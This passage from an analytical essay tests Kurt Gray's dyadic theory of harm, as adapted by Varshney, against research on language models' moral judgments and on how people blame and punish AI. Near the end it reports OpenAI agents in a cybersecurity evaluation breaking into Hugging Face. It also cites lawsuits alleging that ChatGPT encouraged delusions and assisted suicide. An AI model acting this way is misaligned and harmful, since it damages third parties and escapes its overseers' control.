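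To represent moral values as perceptions of harm, a model would have to find possible victims whom the user has not mentioned, an ability researchers have seldom tested. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence and found only one that gave models raw information from which they had to pick out what mattered. Almost all the others presented scenarios already trimmed to the morally relevant facts. The model would also have to guess what the user intends, since a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose.

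Then it would have to compare harms with benefits, and the formula has no term for benefits. Comparing harms with each other is also hard. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave 90 dilemmas to ten fairly small models (at most 26 billion parameters). The models followed flat prohibitions, such as a rule against killing, more reliably than instructions to minimize total harm. By default, nine of the ten put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing harm overall. Singh and colleagues did not collect human answers, so their results don't show whether people would have chosen differently, but they do suggest that lists of prohibitions suit smaller models. When a system's duties to different people conflict, Varshney would have it compute W for each possible wrong, rank the wrongs, and sometimes refer the decision to a human.

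However, W is a strange number for a system to minimize, because it falls when the agent seems to intend less. A system that rated its own intentionality at zero would rate none of its actions as wrong. Varshney, who thinks people tend to see AI as a villain, advises developers to explain in advance how limited a system's agency is, so that people will treat its failures as errors. That might reduce condemnation, but it would not protect anyone.

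### How closely do language models match people?

The scheme needs language models whose ratings of intention, vulnerability and harm roughly match people's. Early results looked excellent. In 2023, Danica Dillion, Gray and two colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's and found a correlation of 0.95.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of those scenarios. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the reworded scenarios, the correlations between people's ratings and those of four models fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.46 and 0.64. Many of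 the rewordings were absurd, such as shutting an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and the models are now old. But shaming and shaving differ in whether anyone gets hurt, and the formula depends on a model detecting that difference.

A high correlation can also hide large errors, because it shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Matthew Grizzard's team compared two old ChatGPT models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with 940 people on 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different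 values. Such errors matter more in a formula that multiplies its inputs, because they compound. If α is 1, a model that rates A, P and H each 20% too high will get a W that is 73% too high.

Newer models still differ from people, mostly in the reasons they give for their judgments. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and, for some of them, choose reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% or 89% of the cases. In everyday cases of wrongdoing, people and models both chose harm most often, but it made up 41.3% of people's reasons and 34.7% of the models'. The models cited disrespect more often than people did, and people cited broken promises and dishonesty more often. The study had only five human judges, all from a broadly Central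 European background. The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests intentionality more directly and includes recent models. It uses a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all rated the doctor's desire to hurt or humiliate the colleague lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points on a six-point scale. They also rated the doctor's desire to help others higher. Models like these would tend to set A too low in the formula when the question is whether someone meant harm.

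Wu and Shi also looked inside a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, for an internal signal of malice that its ratings didn't reflect. As far as they could measure, the signal was weak. Both the signal and the rating rose when they added a sentence giving the whistleblower a grudge. So the model can detect malice when the story supplies a motive, but it infers malice less readily than people do when the story doesn't. Asking such a model to be blunter would not fix this. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that in four of five models, ratings of hostile motives were less closely tied to judgments of character than they were in people. So even a model with the right A may not give it the weight that people do.

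Models also seem to perceive harm more as liberals do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. The models judged cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly. For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If this trend has continued, better models won't necessarily represent the public better. Asking a model to imagine another culture doesn't help much either. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. Varshney acknowledges that this Western bias is an obstacle to his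 plan for community-specific ratings.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) use language models to argue against Gray's theory itself. They found that 14 models represent care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity along separate internal directions, and that strengthening one of these directions made a model endorse that value more. They take this as evidence that moral judgment rests on several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. The inference is weak, because stories about treason and sacrilege have different subjects, and a model could represent them separately even if people condemned both for the harm they perceive. A better test would hold perceived harm constant and check whether a model's condemnation still varied with the foundation. Still, the result suggests that three ratings may discard distinctions the models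 already make.

Gray has also studied whether people value a model's moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), which he coauthored with Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Gray called his own essay on the subject "AI is More Moral than You", but this result is too weak to support that title, since readers may prefer advice because it is fluent or agreeable. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models reason about morality much better than the average person. If he is right, the average person's ratings are a questionable way to judge the models.

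### Predicting condemnation and deciding what is right

Varshney writes that his version of Gray's descriptive theory can also be used to prescribe what AI systems do, but he doesn't explain why a system should act on people's perceptions of harm when those perceptions are mistaken. A system that accurately modeled Anita Bryant's supporters in the 1970s would have rated gay rights as a grave danger to children.

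The formula would also copy people's failures to see harm. Varshney includes a rule that divides a group's perceived vulnerability by the number of people in it, because people often feel less for many victims than for one. Suppose a polluter harms one person and the wrong scores 0.36, using the same ratings as before. If the polluter harms ten people and the group's vulnerability stays at 0.9, each victim's vulnerability is 0.09 and each wrong scores 0.036. The ten wrongs add up to 0.36, so under the formula harming ten people is no worse than harming one. Another rule raises the vulnerability ratings of the observer's own group and the intentionality ratings of outsiders, which would make a system quicker to excuse harm to foreigners and to suspect them of causing harm.

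These rules make sense in a forecast of public outrage, but Varshney doesn't want safety policies to follow all of them. He advises developers to describe victims as specific individuals so that numbers don't dilute concern, and he calls the Knobe effect a bias that policymakers should counteract. However, he can't use Gray's theory to tell which perceptions are biases and which are values. The theory can explain why a vegetarian might think that most people underrate the suffering of chickens while most people might think that the vegetarian overrates it, but it gives no basis for deciding who is right.

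Someone must also decide whose perceptions to use. The two observers of the border detention scored it at 0.36 and 0.12, and the average of 0.24 matches neither observer's view. Varshney warns that such averaging produces a "ghost model" that represents nobody in particular, and he recommends measuring the perceptions of specific communities. This works best when a community mostly agrees. The people who dispute border policy live in the same country, and choosing one side's ratings would settle the dispute in that side's favor. Where a majority sees a minority as dangerous and unfeeling, a system that adopted local perceptions would favor the majority. Varshney suggests collecting separate ratings from the people a policy affects, those who carry it out and those who watch, which would at least reveal the disagreement. He gives no rule for combining the ratings, and animals and future generations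 can't supply any.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that because reasonable people disagree about morality, evaluators should often ask whether a model's judgment is reasonable rather than whether it matches a reference answer. Only 10 of the 69 evaluations they surveyed did so, while 52 compared models with a supposedly correct answer. Their approach would let a system reject Bryant's chain of disasters without having to settle every moral dispute, though it requires someone to decide what is reasonable.

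Developers could start by correcting perceptions that are factually wrong. Whether gay teachers endanger children is an empirical question, and a system could lower H when the evidence shows no danger. But evidence can't settle how much a damaged soul should count, or whether a fetus should count as a victim. Each correction would also replace some of what people perceive with what the developers believe about who gets hurt.

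## Does the account predict how people react when AI causes harm?

People's perceptions of harm may be a good guide to how they will respond when an AI system hurts somebody, even if they are a poor guide to what the system should do. Predicting these reactions is also a fairer test of Gray's theory, which only describes how people make moral judgments.

The theory supports two opposite predictions. If people see AI much as they see Google, as able to plan but not to feel, then AI is an ideal wrongdoer and, because of typecasting, gets no sympathy. A loan officer who treats a customer badly may be exhausted or afraid of the boss, but a machine has no such excuse, so people should condemn it at least as harshly as they would a person. Varshney makes this prediction under the heading "AI as Villain".

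If people think that AI acts without intention, they should be less outraged by it than by a person who did the same thing, because the template requires an intention. Dyadic completion should also lead them to look for a human to blame, such as a programmer or a chief executive.

Both forecasts follow from one theory because "agency" covers planning as well as intending. A chess program plans very well, but few people think it bears its opponent any ill will. Varshney makes both forecasts in one paragraph, where he calls AI systems villains but adds that people can't morally punish or forgive a machine and will therefore look for a developer, company or government to hold accountable. Until researchers measure how much intention people see in a particular system, Gray's theory is compatible with either strong or weak outrage. Once they have measured it, the theory predicts that people who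 see more intention in the machine will condemn it more for the same damage.

### Less outrage at biased algorithms

Gray's own experiments mostly support the forecast of weaker outrage. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Gray ran nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants did not want machines to make moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Participants therefore doubted the machines' agency as well as their experience, whereas the villain forecast requires people to see machines as high in agency. A harm-based account has trouble explaining why participants objected to decisions with good outcomes, although they may have been thinking of the damage a machine could do next time. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the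 machine to an advisory role, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

Being angry at a machine's decision is different from not wanting it to decide in the first place. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), by Bigman, Gray and colleagues, reports eight studies of anger at gender discrimination in hiring, one of them with tech workers. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and the researchers attributed this to people seeing less prejudice in the algorithm. People were also less likely to find the company legally liable for an algorithm's discrimination. They gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

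*A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar experiment on lending by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder of the University of Zurich. Their 310 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, each read two stories about a bank that rates loan applicants from one to five stars. In one story an employee gave the ratings, and in the other an AI system did. Both gave fewer stars to applicants with foreign-sounding names than to equally qualified applicants with domestic-sounding ones. Participants felt less outrage at the AI than at the employee, and less still if they had read that the AI learned its bias from decades of lending data, dating from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less and banks thought them less creditworthy.

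Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) report the same pattern for punishment in *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*. People wanted to punish a discriminating algorithm less than a discriminating human because they thought it had less free will. They wanted to punish the algorithm more when it was more humanlike, and people who tend to see human qualities in things were also more punitive. This comes close to the test that Gray's theory needs. But a humanlike algorithm may also seem more able to feel, and typecasting implies that this should have lowered the blame.

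Together, these studies are good evidence that people condemn a machine less when they see less intention behind what it does. They are weaker evidence for Gray's theory in particular, because courts have long distinguished murder from manslaughter by intent, and Haidt could accept every one of these results. Also, one study measured prejudice and another measured free will, and neither is obviously the same as the intention in Gray's template.

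### Paying to punish a machine

Experiments published in 2026 complicate this picture. In Eng and Yam (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*, people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. Dolan (2026) reports in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* that the more than 6,000 participants got about as angry at unfair algorithms as at unfair humans and retaliated just as often, even at a cost to themselves.

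In their first main study, Eng and Yam found that people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. Later studies replicated only some of that study's findings. The lower satisfaction partly fits Gray's theory, because punishment is supposed to make the wrongdoer suffer, and people think a machine can't. Dolan reports that people had a stronger sense of justice if the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers.

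*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offenses, but doubted that this would deter anyone or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which machines would need to pay damages. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI fails to give the public what it expects.

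Having money at stake may not explain why Eng and Yam's results differ from the earlier studies, in which people read about strangers and went easier on algorithms. An experiment by Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza also used real money, but found more leniency toward AI. As Whitehead explains in *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, a partner proposed to keep 90 cents and give the participant 10, and the participant could accept or get nothing. TechRound reports that 49.2% accepted the offer from a supposed AI and 37.5% accepted it from a human. About half of the participants therefore still gave up money to reject the supposed AI's unfair offer.

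| Study | What happened | Response | AI compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues | Gender bias in hiring | Outrage | Weaker |
| Forstmann and Sonder | Ethnic bias in lending | Outrage | Weaker |
| Xu and colleagues | Discrimination | Wish to punish | Weaker |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | Unfair split of money | Rejecting the offer | Weaker (50.8% against 62.5%) |
| Eng and Yam | Unfair treatment | Retaliating | About equal |

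So being the victim can't explain the whole difference. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, also note earlier findings that even members of groups protected by discrimination law don't always react badly to discriminatory algorithms.

The type of wrongdoing may be a better explanation. Discrimination seems worse when it comes from contempt, and people readily suspect a human of contempt but not a program. A stingy offer is unfair whatever the motive, so the machine's lack of malice matters less. This would reconcile the discrimination studies with Eng and Yam's, though it wouldn't explain the 10-cent offer result. Forstmann and Sonder also had every participant read about both the employee and the AI, which invites a comparison that people might not make on their own.

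Gray's theory can explain all of these results if Eng and Yam's participants saw more intention in the machine than the other participants did. To test that, researchers would have to run the discrimination story and the money game with the same algorithm, ask participants how much it intended to hurt anyone, and see whether those ratings explain the difference in reactions. If people saw no more intention in the money game than in the discrimination story but were still as angry at the algorithm as they would be at a human, the theory would be wrong about what causes their anger.

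### Looking for a human to blame

The theory also predicts that people who can't blame the machine will look for someone they can blame. In *The Existence of Manual Mode Increases Human Blame for AI Mistakes* (2024), Mads Arnestad, Gray and two colleagues found something close to this. People like to have a manual mode that lets them take over from an AI system, even if it costs more and the AI is more efficient. But when the AI makes a mistake, such as crashing a self-driving car, observers blame the human more if a manual mode existed, even when the human had no time to use it. The researchers attribute this to observers seeing the human as more of a cause of the accident and more easily imagining the human preventing it.

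This shows that blame can move to a human, but only if that person seemed to have some control. It doesn't show that people search for a culprit whenever a machine fails, and other evidence suggests that blame sometimes disappears. According to *Hiding Behind Machines*, people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine rather than to another human.

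That is the reverse of what dyadic completion would suggest. A human assistant has intentions and can take some of the blame, while a machine should leave its user as the only candidate. Varshney's version has the same problem, because he says people treat an intermediary as a mere tool of the mastermind, and a machine fits that description better than a person does. The finding that people were less likely to hold a company liable for its algorithm also conflicts with the prediction. Gray and Schein accept that a less direct causal link reduces blame, but the link is equally indirect when the intermediary is a person.

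### Is opposition to AI about harm at all?

Many people object to AI before it has harmed them. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues ask whether these objections are moral convictions or practical worries. The newest version of the paper combines 69,890 headlines with surveys in which most opponents said that proof of benefit would not change their view. The surveys matter more here, because headlines show how journalists present AI and are only indirect evidence of why people oppose it.

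An earlier version reported that most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and AI in the law disregarded potential risks as well as benefits. A single general tendency to moralize AI explained people's attitudes better than separate concerns about each use did. The researchers conclude that moral opposition comes first and that claims about AI's effects on people and society are later rationalizations. Haidt drew a similar conclusion from the story of Mark and Julie.

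If they are right, Gray has the order backwards. People who opposed AI art because they thought it hurt artists should want to know whether it does. If each objection came from seeing a particular victim, opinions about AI in art, companionship and law might also vary more independently, since an illustrator, a lonely teenager and a defendant have little in common.

Part of this case is weaker than it looks. Most people who oppose torture would also refuse to change their minds if someone proved that it worked, yet they clearly see a victim. Refusing to weigh benefits therefore shows that a conviction is firm, but not much about where it came from. A single underlying attitude also can't show whether the moral opposition or the perception of harm came first. People may see AI itself as dangerous, and so expect victims wherever anyone uses it.

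Gray has more trouble explaining why people disregard the risks. He would reply with the dyadic loop, in which someone who starts with a slight sense that AI art cheats artists comes to see it as wrong, then sees more harm in it, and eventually stops caring about evidence either way. People may also still perceive harm after calculating that the risk is small, as they do when they fear flying. This is plausible, but the loop would produce the same survey answers if the sense of wrongness came first, so it makes the theory consistent with those answers without providing evidence for it.

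To separate the two accounts, researchers could start surveying people before they have an opinion about some new use of AI, ask them repeatedly how harmful and how wrong it seems, and check which answer changes first. They could also vary the harm directly, by having half the participants read about a music generator trained on recordings taken without permission and the other half about one trained on the work of musicians who all volunteered and were well paid. If the second group saw much less harm but objected as strongly as the first, Gray's account of their opposition would fail. If their objections weakened along with the perceived harm, it would be much harder to call talk of harm a rationalization.

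### What predicts which uses people accept

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans, representative in sex, age and politics, about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each participant saw 12, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The researchers predicted the average rating of each one from the pattern among the other 99. Together, the five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation in acceptability.

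Perceived risk and benefit together explained 69.6%, so risk alone can hardly have explained more. Risk is a particularly poor guide in the examples below. The last three columns give the share of participants who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 26% | 97% |
| AI version of yourself that talks to others after your death | 2.42 | 30% | 30% | 92% |
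| AI-improved dating profile | 3.23 | 19% | 84% | 35% |
| Self-driving car with nobody onboard | 3.43 | 94% | 3% | 28% |
| AI managing your personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 1% | 7% |

Gray can easily explain the dating profile, because it deceives whoever reads it. The robot romance is harder to explain, because most participants did not call it risky. Nearly all called it unnatural, and they found it about as unacceptable as letting AI sentence criminals without human review (1.85). Across all 100 uses, the correlation between unnaturalness and risk was only 0.18, which resembles Piazza's result for impurity.

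However, "risky" is a poor measure of perceived harm. Someone might think that loving a robot degrades a person without thinking it risky, and Eriksson and colleagues did not ask who gets hurt. People may also tick whatever fits their overall opinion. To remove this influence, the researchers averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the five qualities then explained only 46.6% of the variation. We would expect this drop if disapproval makes a use of AI look worse in other respects, as the dyadic loop implies, but honest disagreement about the risks would also produce it. A company that wants to know what the public will tolerate should ask about more than risk.

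Survey respondents also had little sympathy for AI itself. On average, they found it acceptable to shut down a system that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24), which fits the villain forecast. But they disapproved of being consistently rude to a voice assistant (2.82). If people think an assistant has no feelings to hurt, it isn't clear whom they see as the victim. They may think rudeness is bad for the person being rude.

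### Two cases from 2026

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The case closely fits Gray's template because it involves vulnerable victims, severe suffering, and an accused agent that is a company run by people.

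In the other case, no person had evidently suffered. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents planned and coordinated the attack, but without obvious malice. Varshney's formula gives a company a vulnerability of about zero, so the wrong should also score about zero. Yet California sued OpenAI in November. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

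The two cases are weak evidence for dyadic completion, in which people would see the public as the missing victim and the company as the missing wrongdoer. A lawsuit is poor evidence of how people make moral judgments, because lawyers must name a defendant who can pay or change its conduct, which rules out a chatbot. The state can also reasonably worry about what such agents might do next without imagining a victim of what they did in July. The two cases show how Gray's categories apply to real disputes, but a theory based on negligence would fit them just as well.

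### Managing blame after a failure

Drawing on the theory, Varshney recommends that one identifiable human be accountable for an AI system, because blame spread over a group leaves each member with only a small share. He also advises developers to apologize openly when a system does damage. They should acknowledge the harm, explain it by the system's constraints rather than any hidden intention, and make clear that the system's agency is limited.

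Some of this would probably work. Forstmann and Sonder's explanation of where the bias came from made people less angry at the AI, and Eng and Yam's participants felt that more justice had been done when a machine responded to punishment. But people can react in these ways even if no one is better off. A company can easily make a machine sound hurt, and a promise to be fairer helps people only if the company keeps it.

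Naming one accountable person carries a different risk. It helps if that person has the authority to delay a release or withdraw a system, but otherwise the company has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. Arnestad and Gray's experiments suggest that the public will blame that person, since participants blamed a human who could in theory have taken control, even when there was no time to do so.

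The Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia argues that people need outrage and blame to spot injustice and hold wrongdoers accountable, and Dolan notes that outrage drives boycotts and demands for new policies. So a company that follows Varshney's advice should also have to show that it has fixed the problem, for instance by publishing approval rates before and after the repair. Otherwise a bank could reduce anger by explaining its biased system and apologizing for it, while still giving fewer stars to applicants with foreign-sounding names.
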